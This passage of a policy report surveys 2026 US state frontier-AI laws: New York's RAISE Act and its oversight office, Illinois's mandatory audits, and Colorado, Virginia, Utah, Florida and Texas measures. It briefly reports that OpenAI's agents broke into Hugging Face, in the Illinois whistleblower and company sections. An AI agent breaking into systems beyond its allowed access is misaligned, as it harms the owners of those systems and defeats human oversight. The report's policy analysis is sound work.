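The developers fund the office through compulsory fees that divide its costs among them, which protects DIGIT's budget from the state's other spending priorities. DIGIT also needs people who can judge what the companies send it, and hiring began late. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance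 at an AI security company.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the registration portal opened on 10 November. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to complete registration. DIGIT's first annual report is due a year later. It will present any incidents in combined, anonymized form and may recommend changes to the law.

On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office. The unit will enforce state AI laws, investigate possible harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit was still hiring six weeks before the law's start date. James's office had already publicized a portal where technology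 workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development, which partly makes up for the whistleblower section missing from the law.

Hochul had become more willing to regulate AI by then. In July 2026 she halted construction of large data centres for a year. This could slow AI development but does not make any particular model safer. When she introduced Gilman in September, she said the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", Spangler reported.

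### A favour to industry or a common standard

The American Prospect argued that Hochul had sided with the technology interests that raised money for her. Her changes match what much of the industry had requested. A representative of Tech:NYC had said publicly that the group wanted the RAISE Act to look more like SB 53, and Hochul's redline made the two more alike.

The evidence about her motives is weaker. She also accepted money from the bill's supporters, and one of the magazine's sources suggested that she had delayed the decision to collect from both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores in the same week as the redline. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that this had frightened her, but that is only a guess. Whatever her motives, she removed the strictest duties from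 the bill the legislature had passed and moved its start date back by more than nine months.

On the more favourable reading, New York gained legal protection by sharing California's text. Opponents of state AI laws often complain of a "patchwork" in which every state imposes different rules. That complaint can support a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far a state may burden trade between states. Mondaq named this as one likely federal argument against the RAISE Act. The argument is harder to make when two of the largest states use the same definitions and require nearly the same documents. Companies also save money because one safety framework can serve both states, and other states can copy a text that has already passed twice.

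These benefits are limited. A company could have obeyed both SB 53 and the original RAISE Act by following the stricter rule on each point, since neither required anything the other prohibited. A shared text also doesn't help against another argument on Mondaq's list, that forcing companies to publish safety documents violates their freedom of speech. If a court accepted that argument against California's law, New York's would be vulnerable for the same reason. The political attack has also continued. In September 2026, six months after Hochul signed the amendments, a White House official responded to her criticism of Trump by warning of "a patchwork of conflicting state laws".

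The final law also shows that New York could be stricter than California, since a company can comply with both states' laws despite New York's shorter deadline, higher fines and registration system. Hochul could have accepted the legislature's wider definition of an incident while keeping California's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Companies would have kept most of the savings, and the state would have heard about dangerous failures before anyone was hurt.

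## Illinois: a governor signs mandatory audits

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed SB 315, which makes Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Most of the act follows California's SB 53, often word for word. Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, higher fines for repeat violations and registration system resemble those in New York's RAISE Act. The audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins (2026), although California's legislators considered one for SB 53 before cutting it.

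### How an audit works

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the duty begins.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor doesn't need a licence, so an accountancy firm that had hired a few such experts could probably qualify. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the audit's result. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm that also earns consulting fees from a developer could audit that developer.

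The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and report whether the developer has substantially complied with one section of the act, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of the risks from internal use, and false statements. The section also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what it promised. The auditor does not decide whether the promises were good enough or whether a model is safe to release. The law firm Akerman calls the bill "intentionally modest".

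An audit could still settle some disputes, such as whether OpenAI broke its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Illinois act would require an auditor to state whether the company had followed its framework and explain any material deviation.

Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents a developer publishes. The developer may require them to read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are reasonable for a company with valuable secrets, but an auditor with few notes will find it harder to defend an unfavourable finding later.

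The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, recommend improvements, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must say what kind of information it removed and why.

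The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general receive the redacted copy too, and the act doesn't entitle them to the unredacted one on request. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

A bad audit report has no automatic consequence. The act does not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, and no official can suspend a model because of a bad report. But a developer that breaks its framework violates the act, so the report could give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit.

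### Dates, penalties and the federal alternative

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of its main duties begin a year later. The act sets separate dates for registration, frameworks and audits. Its other duties have no specified date, so they appear to start when the act takes effect.

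| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the emergency management agency every year and pay a share of its costs | Large frontier developers | January 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | All frontier developers | January 2027 |
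| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | January 2027 |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | All frontier developers | January 2027 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | January 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor | Large frontier developers | January 2028 |

The later date for frameworks matters little because SB 53 has required large developers to publish them since January 2026. The delay to audits matters more, and the act also sets no deadline for an auditor to finish, so the first public report might not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

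Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to a large developer that skips the audit, violates its framework, fails to report an incident, fails to publish a required document or makes a prohibited false statement. A company with billions in revenue could afford to skip an audit and pay the penalty, though the lawsuit would be public. After a hearing, the emergency agency can separately fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day.

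Illinois protects more whistleblowers than California does. The act amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith, whether or not they work on safety. However, the new act defines a critical safety incident the same way California's law does. If Illinois officials interpret the definition as California officials did, a developer would not have to report an event like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

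Like California's SB 53, the act lets developers follow a designated federal standard instead. SB 53 allows this only for incident reporting, while a developer in Illinois could satisfy the whole act to the extent that it met the federal standard.

In return, Illinois sets stricter conditions for the federal standard, which must require independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's own. The federal audits must cover incident reporting, which is outside the section of the act that Illinois's auditors check. The White House's instruction to hire outside auditors would qualify only if it came with equivalent rules on incidents and on the audits themselves. Regardless of the clause, Congress could still displace the act with a weaker law.

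### The governor's part

Pritzker seems to have had much less influence on the text than Newsom had on SB 53 or Hochul on the RAISE Act. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes months of hearings and private talks involving legislators, OpenAI and Anthropic, but mentions no role for the governor's office. Both companies had hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital.

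Capitol News Illinois reported that late amendments specified what an audit should include, ruled out private lawsuits and made developers pay for administering the act. The fees will go to the emergency management agency, which is part of Pritzker's administration, so his staff may have asked for the fees. There is no public evidence that Pritzker asked for the audits.

The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0 a week later, on 27 May. Pritzker said that evening that he intended to sign it, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Announcing this so early left him little room to bargain over the text.

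Pritzker had a chance to remove the audits. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a letter for the trade group NetChoice, Bos (2026) asked him to veto the bill or use his amendatory veto to strike only the audit clause. Legislators could have accepted that change by a simple majority or restored the original bill with three-fifths of each house. The bill had far more votes in May than an override required, and the Senate's Republican leader was a co-sponsor, although some Democrats might have hesitated to override a governor of their own party. By refusing, Pritzker kept a strict provision industry groups wanted him to drop, but the legislature deserves most of the credit for it.

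At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He wanted the states to build a national framework in the meantime. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois together have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market.

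That market estimate comes from people who wanted the bill to pass, but the argument doesn't depend much on it. A developer has no reason to write a separate safety framework for Illinois, so an audit there will test the promises it makes to customers everywhere. The whole country therefore gets some of the benefit of one state's audit, although other states don't gain the power to punish any violations the auditor finds.

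### Where the companies stood

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, though they had backed different bills earlier in the session. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing SB 3444, under which a developer with a published safety plan would not have been liable for 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported SB 3261, which would have required plans for public safety and child protection, and made developers liable for some serious harms to children.

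SB 315 contains neither the shield nor the rules on children. Its duties do not limit anyone's rights or remedies under existing law, so a victim of a catastrophe could still sue for negligence. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, its sponsor, had earlier carried a bill with child protections. She told Moore that she changed course because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the negotiations.

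OpenAI supported the law but wanted limits on state regulation. Nine days after the signing, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed independent audits among the essential parts of a national standard. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the three states for "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt. But he warned other states against "policy creep" and said that highly technical reviews belonged with federal experts. On that view, Illinois had gone about as far as a state should. A month later, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules.

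Several trade groups opposed the bill, including NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet. Their main target was the audit clause.

### The case for and against compulsory audits

Audits supply the verification that SB 53 lacks. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. It compares the Illinois audits with those under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Anthropic similarly argued that the bill turned the leading labs' voluntary practices into a baseline for everyone. That baseline also suits Anthropic's interests, since a company that already spends heavily on safety gains when its competitors have to prove that they do too.

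Opponents replied that nobody was qualified to do the audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network said that no American company was accredited to audit frontier models, Beecher Local reported in *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). Kudon was right about accreditation, but the act requires only competence. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped to shape the bill, pointed to specialist AI evaluation firms and traditional auditors as candidates. Only a handful of companies will need an audit, so the market can start with few auditors. The harder problem is probably finding people who understand frontier models and do not depend on the labs for work.

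CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), from another technology trade group, asked Illinois to first study whether credible auditors and standards existed, as Virginia had decided to do. CTA (2026), the consumer technology industry's association, wanted legislators to wait for results from California and New York. Waiting would have taught them little about audits, because neither state requires any. A study might have produced a better law, but few firms will invest in auditing AI without customers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) argues that the requirement will itself encourage expertise and methods to develop, and that the 2028 start date leaves enough time.

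California is addressing the same problem by certifying verifiers, though no one is required to hire them yet. Its certification criteria are due eight months before the Illinois audits begin, so a developer could hire a California-certified verifier for its Illinois audit and cite the certification as good evidence of the verifier's competence.

The lack of settled standards is a better objection. Bos wrote that no generally accepted auditing standards exist for frontier model safety, and that companies cannot comply with standards nobody has written. This would be a serious flaw if the auditor had to judge safety, but ordinary auditing methods are more useful for checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, who approved the results and whether anyone recorded an exception. The act does not say how much evidence an auditor needs or what counts as substantial compliance, so two competent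 auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company. NYU Stern's centre suggests that the emergency agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

Bos also warned that the audits would drive AI development out of Illinois and burden start-ups most. Neither claim fits the act well. A developer's duties do not depend on having offices in Illinois, so leaving the state would not remove them, and companies with revenue of $500 million or less do not need an audit.

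Developers choose and pay their own auditors, a more troubling weakness that the trade groups did not raise in their letters. The ban on fees that depend on results prevents the crudest form of pressure. But a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois could have assigned auditors to companies, as California's November report suggests considering, or limited how often a developer may change them. Publishing the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest gives outsiders some chance of noticing a weak audit, if not too much is redacted.

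Even an honest and skilled auditor can only check what the framework contains. Wisor told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, have an auditor confirm it, and "it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". NYU Stern's centre says several labs make commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that they "may also solicit external expert input". Audits could encourage vaguer commitments, because companies write their own and precise ones are easier to fail. Illinois adopted California's looser wording on what a framework must describe. New York's wording is stricter, so a company that publishes one framework for all three states may give its Illinois auditor more to check.

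## Governors in Colorado, Virginia, Utah, Texas and Florida

The governors who signed frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are all Democrats whose party also controls the state legislature. Elsewhere, governors have mostly dealt with other kinds of AI, especially software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Of the main measures in five other states, only Utah's HB 286 was aimed specifically at frontier developers.

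| State | Measure | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | SB 24-205 (2024) | AI used in hiring, lending and similar decisions | Signed, twice postponed or paused, then repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 (2026) | The same decisions | Signed; duties begin in January 2027 |
| Virginia | HB 2094 (2025) | The same kind of decisions | Vetoed |
| Utah | HB 286 (2026) | Frontier models | Died in the House |
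| Florida | SB 482 and SB 2D (2026) | Chatbots, children and personal data | Passed the Senate twice; the House did not take it up |
| Texas | HB 149 (2025) | AI systems of any size, and a regulatory sandbox | In force since January 2026 |

A law on hiring or lending can still affect a frontier developer if an employer or bank uses the developer's model to screen applicants. But these laws deal with unfair decisions about individuals and do not require anyone to test whether a model can help build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

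### Colorado's first law and a reluctant signature

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies in the 1990s, signed SB 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, on 17 May 2024. It was the first broad state law on AI in the country. It covered "high-risk" systems, defined as those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about matters such as employment, housing, loans and education.

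*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) lists the Act's main duties. Developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system) had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to disclose how they had trained a system and its risks of discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, carry out impact assessments and tell people when a system played a part in a decision about them.

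The Colorado Sun (2024) explained that the act applied whether or not a company meant to discriminate. A lender's software might not be given an applicant's race and still reject black applicants more often, because it has learned from old loans to treat certain neighbourhoods as bad risks. A rejected applicant can't see that pattern, and the lender may not notice it without checking, which the impact assessments would have required.

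Polis's administration had wanted a task force instead of a law, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). The sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, refused. He had worked with Connecticut senator James Maroney on identical bills that other states could adopt. Connecticut's bill failed after its governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto it, but Rodriguez went ahead with his alone. The Colorado House passed it 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7.

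Polis signed the bill "with reservations", although a veto would probably have stood because the bill's supporters in the House were three votes short of the two-thirds needed to override one. In a letter to legislators, he objected to the bill's "complex compliance regime" and worried that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation and competition. *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes his call for a federal approach that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators".

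Colorado Governor Jared Polis told reporters in May 2024 that he was comfortable with the state's AI bill because it would not take effect until February 2026, which left time for improvements. He signed it later that month, leaving 21 months to change the law before it took effect.

Consumer advocates and technology companies both disliked parts of the law. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, said the law's definition of AI could cover all software. It also complained that people could appeal any decision that went against them, whether or not the software had discriminated. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the enforcement was weak and the exemption for small businesses "way too broad", but he still considered the bill as good as he could have hoped for.

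Less than a month after the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised to rewrite the law. In their open letter, published by the State of Colorado (2024), they cited warnings from local businesses about high costs. They proposed a narrower definition of AI, a focus on developers rather than small companies that use other people's software, and a shift from advance disclosure to investigations by the attorney general "after the fact". They were also open to delaying the law. This was a large shift for Weiser, whose office had testified during the session that the bill might have too few guardrails.

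The shift to later investigations would have changed the law the most, because people rarely know that software has treated them worse than others and so have no reason to complain.

### Delay, a lawsuit and repeal

In 2025 Colorado legislators could not agree on a new text for the state's AI law, so they delayed it. On 28 August the state moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado*. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws that year, Governor Polis's office told the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that a strong national policy superseding state law would be best.

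On 9 April 2026 xAI, the frontier developer that makes the Grok models, sued Weiser in federal court to block the act. This was the main challenge to the act, which was not about frontier AI. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* counts six constitutional claims. xAI argued that the act forced developers to express the state's views on contested subjects, burdened trade between states, was too vague to follow and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

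The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It relied on equal protection alone, with two arguments:

- The act compelled discrimination, because a company liable for unintended differences between groups would have to adjust its system by race or sex to remove them.
- The act authorised discrimination, because it exempted systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

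If a court accepted the first argument in full, it would also cast doubt on claims over unintended discriminatory effects, which federal employment law has recognised since a Supreme Court decision in 1971. The second argument attacked a single clause, which Colorado could delete while keeping the rest of the law. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) presented the case as part of a wider campaign against "woke DEI ideology" in AI products.

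No court has ruled on any of this. Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, and Chung (2026) granted it on 27 April in *Minute Order*. The order bars Weiser from enforcing the act or opening an investigation over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI must request that injunction within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

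As worded, the order does not limit the pause to one company, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) treated it as a pause for everyone. Cooper and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as a promise not to enforce the act against xAI.

Four days after the order, Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 to replace the act. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate gave final approval 34 to 1 and the House passed the bill 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old act's start date. The push to revise the old act began before the lawsuit, though the lawsuit may have hurried legislators. Polis had been asking them to revise it for two years, and he, Weiser and Rodriguez had set out much of the direction in their 2024 letter.

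### What Colorado dropped and what it kept

The new law covers automated decision-making technology, which it defines as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, used to help make a decision about someone. Most duties apply only if the output materially influences a consequential decision.

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required of developers and deployers | Dropped |
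| Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Exemption for systems meant to increase diversity | Included | Dropped |
| Documents that developers give deployers | How they trained the system and its risks of discrimination | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and instructions for human review |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Required |
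| Rights after an unfavourable decision | Appeal | An explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review |
| Start | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) singles out the loss of the duty to prevent discrimination, while Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) singles out the loss of bias audits. The two changes are connected because discrimination usually shows only when someone compares the results for many people, which SB 26-189 does not require any company to do. The new rights help someone whose file contains a mistake, such as another person's debt, but they do much less against discrimination.

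Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and SB 26-189 sets out how courts should divide fault between a developer and a deployer in discrimination lawsuits. This is useful because each could otherwise blame the other, but the person suing still has to find the evidence.

The new law may cover more organizations than the 2024 act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that it applies to companies of any size and to nonprofits. The 2024 act had an exemption for small businesses, which Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had said they wanted to spare. A small employer that screens applicants with purchased software may now have some duties, though fewer than a large employer would have had under the 2024 act.

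California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's law also covers tools that merely assist a decision. In many cases, California's regulations require businesses to let people opt out, which Colorado's law does not.

Enforcement will probably start slowly. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and a chance to fix the violation if possible. Weiser's department published draft rules on 6 October and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least a year between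 the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. He is right that a later attorney general could ignore the promise, but the statute requires the 60-day notice.

The April court order also still protects companies. The law will take effect in January unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). If Weiser adopts the final rules on the last permitted day, 1 January, xAI will have until 29 January to request an injunction, and the court will need time to decide, so violations in the law's first months may go unpunished. The court's docket showed no injunction request by mid-November. xAI has less to challenge without the discrimination duty and the diversity exemption, but it could still argue that the required documents force it to speak.

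Polis called the new law "a model for the rest of the country", according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026). Representative Javier Mabrey, a Democrat who voted for it, said that "some regulation is better than none" but that Coloradans deserved much stronger protection. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Rodriguez described his first law as "pretty aggressive" and perhaps a little ahead of its time.

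Colorado had hoped its 2024 act would be a model for other states, but Polis signed it and then kept it from taking effect, with considerable help from the legislature and the attorney general. Nobody can therefore say whether the act's assessments would have reduced discrimination or cost as much as businesses feared.

### Virginia's veto

Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, shared Polis's objection but acted on it at once, vetoing HB 2094 on 24 March 2025. The bill would have required safeguards against algorithmic discrimination in employment, lending, health care, housing and insurance (Levi and Ridgway, *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions About the Future*, 2025). Youngkin called it "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework", according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). In his veto message, he put the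 cost to AI developers at nearly $30 million and argued that start-ups and small businesses would suffer most, National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) reported. The bill had passed narrowly, so legislators had little hope of overriding him. Companies that contract with state agencies still had to meet the AI standards in Youngkin's 2024 executive order, the law firm Ogletree Deakins noted, but other private businesses gained no new duties. Colorado's slower route left residents with a right to an explanation and a human review.

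### Utah's frontier bill and the White House

In January 2026 Utah Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google executive, introduced HB 286, which resembled California's SB 53. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required frontier developers to publish public safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and given legal protection to employees who reported dangers. The duty to publish plans would have applied to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Better Utah Institute, and PYMNTS reported a maximum penalty of $1 million. Both figures match California's.

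Fiefia's bill would also have required developers to publish plans for protecting children, a subject SB 53 leaves out. He told the House that a teenager named Adam had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life, and that its developer had rushed the product out and ignored its own safety protocols. A House committee approved the bill unanimously.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), declaring the administration "categorically opposed" to the bill and calling it "unfixable". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the memo went to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican leader in the state Senate, although the bill was still in the House. The administration gave no legal argument, and by calling the bill unfixable it ruled out amendments, the usual way of settling such disputes.

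The memo had no legal force, but days later the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, which means setting it aside on the calendar, and the House never held a final vote. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Schultz promised further study and said he understood the administration's concerns. Parents RISE!, an advocacy group, complained to state officials that "unelected officials in D.C." had killed a bill it saw as the bare minimum.

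The bill never left the House, so Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, had no chance to sign or veto it. He has argued that protecting children from AI is the states' job (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). That argument supports the child-protection plans more directly than the plans for catastrophic risks, which are no greater in Utah than elsewhere. A governor could consistently want his legislature to address child protection and leave catastrophic risks to Congress.

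Federal pressure is the most likely reason HB 286 failed, since the bill had met no opposition in committee and stalled within days of the memo. AI bills in Utah also faced other obstacles that year. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* lists four that failed, including one on companion chatbots that passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate.

HB 286's failure matters beyond Utah because it would have been the first frontier law in a Republican-run state, months before Illinois's. Some Republicans support such laws, as SB 315 showed three months later when the Illinois House voted for it with no votes against. But Republican leaders in Utah control which bills reach the floor, and they had more reason than the Republican minority in Illinois to avoid a dispute with a president of their own party.

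### Florida's governor and an unwilling House

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, also a Republican, opposes federal efforts to override state AI laws. News From The States quoted him warning of an "age of darkness and deceit" if states set no limits on the technology. WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) describes him as one of the few Republicans to break with President Trump on the subject.

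In December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, Senator Tom Leek filed the bill DeSantis wanted. According to Plural Policy's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), children would have needed a parent's consent to open an account on a companion chatbot, a program that simulates a friend or partner. AI companies could not have sold users' personal information unless they first removed identifying details. The bill did not address frontier models, so a company such as OpenAI might have had to change its products for Florida's children but would not have had to assess or report catastrophic risks.

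The Senate passed the bill, SB 482, 35 to 2 in early March, but the House did not advance it. Speaker Daniel Perez said the federal government should handle the issue, WUSF (2026) reported. DeSantis then called the legislature back for a special session in late April, and on its first day the Senate passed a refiled version, SB 2D, 37 to 1, according to Costeines (2026) in *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*. The Florida Channel's *4/28/26 Capitol Update Extended* (2026) reported that the House declined to take up any of the governor's priority bills.

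AI policy explains only part of this. Perez's House opposed most of DeSantis's ideas, and the House and Senate were on such poor terms that they had barely begun to negotiate a budget. Perez may have sincerely preferred a federal law, but the White House's position also gave him a respectable reason to refuse a governor he was already fighting.

Jason Brodeur, the senator who sponsored the second version, called it "probably dead" for now, according to The Daily Signal's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*. A Republican operative suggested that DeSantis could try again in November, when Perez would no longer be speaker. The state has also taken OpenAI to court, which does not require a House vote.

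A governor can stop a bill more easily than get one passed. Youngkin stopped a bill in Virginia by himself, but DeSantis could not get a vote in the Florida House, even with the support of almost the whole Senate and the power to summon the legislature.

### Sandboxes in Utah and Texas

Utah and Texas also let companies test AI under relaxed rules, an arrangement officials call a regulatory sandbox. In Utah, a company signs an agreement with the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates its field. The agreement changes how a particular rule applies to the company for a limited period, while all other laws still apply. The office says that, in return, companies accept limits on what they can do, keep certain safeguards, tell users what they need to know and submit to audits.

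The first agreement was with ElizaChat, which makes an app that schools can offer teenagers to improve their mental wellness, according to The Enterprise, a Utah business newspaper. An agreement may grant limited exemptions from existing laws or reduce fines for breaking them. That could help a start-up that is unsure whether an old rule on therapy or counselling applies to software. Officials can also see how the product affects real users before they decide whether to change the rule.

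The office's public overview of the programme does not give the total number of companies. Under a provision in a 2026 bill amending the programme, published by the Utah Legislature, the office must report to a legislative committee by 30 November each year on participation, findings and any agreements it has signed. The Better Utah Institute's summary of the bill describes regular audits and up to two 12-month extensions instead of one. The bill also changes the programme's goal from encouraging AI "development" to "responsible deployment". These changes suggest that legislators wanted closer supervision and longer trials, but they are not evidence that the trials made any product safer.

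Texas created its sandbox in HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed in June 2025. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* defines a developer as anyone who develops an AI system offered in the state. This includes frontier developers, but the act gives them no special duties. The act requires disclosures to consumers and lets the attorney general seek penalties, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025).

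The Texas *Business and Commerce Code* allows a company in the state's programme to test a system for a limited time without a licence or registration that state law would otherwise require. The Department of Information Resources runs the programme in consultation with a new state AI council. Government Technology reported that a department official told its board the council's members had yet to be appointed. The department has not announced how many private participants the programme has. It also runs separate sandboxes for state agencies, but the agencies' tests are weak evidence of how private companies would behave.

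Neither Utah nor Texas appears to have announced a frontier developer as a sandbox participant. A frontier developer would have little reason to join, because a sandbox offers relief from rules and neither state has frontier safety rules to relax. Officials also wouldn't learn much from a trial of a therapy app about whether the model behind it could help someone attack a power grid. They would need the developer's own test results, and HB 286 would have required at least a published summary of them.

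## State purchasing rules for AI

A governor whose legislature will not pass a frontier AI law can still decide which AI the state buys and on what terms. Governor Newsom has issued two executive orders on the subject, N-12-23 in September 2023 and N-5-26 in March 2026, and California's standard contracts now contain AI terms. Most of the resulting rules govern how public employees use AI. A few concern how companies build it, but there is little sign that they have changed a frontier model.

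### Why the state needs no new statute

A state that sets conditions on its own purchases is not regulating companies, because they can turn down the contract. California's legislature had already given the executive branch the job of writing technology contracts. Section 12101.2 of the Public Contract Code directs the Department of General Services to negotiate standard terms in advance with interested computing and telecommunications vendors. The governor can therefore ask the department for AI terms without a legislative vote.

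Purchasing rules are also harder to challenge than regulation. The dormant Commerce Clause, which opponents of state AI laws often cite, generally does not restrict a state that acts as an ordinary buyer. But in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders for state contracts if they did business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. Federal conditions may also apply when federal money pays for a purchase.

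### Executive Order N-12-23 and what followed

The first order dealt with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It set agencies a series of deadlines, according to the State of California's *Executive order*:

- within 60 days, a report on useful applications and their risks, and an inventory of high-risk uses
- by January 2024, guidelines on purchasing, use and training
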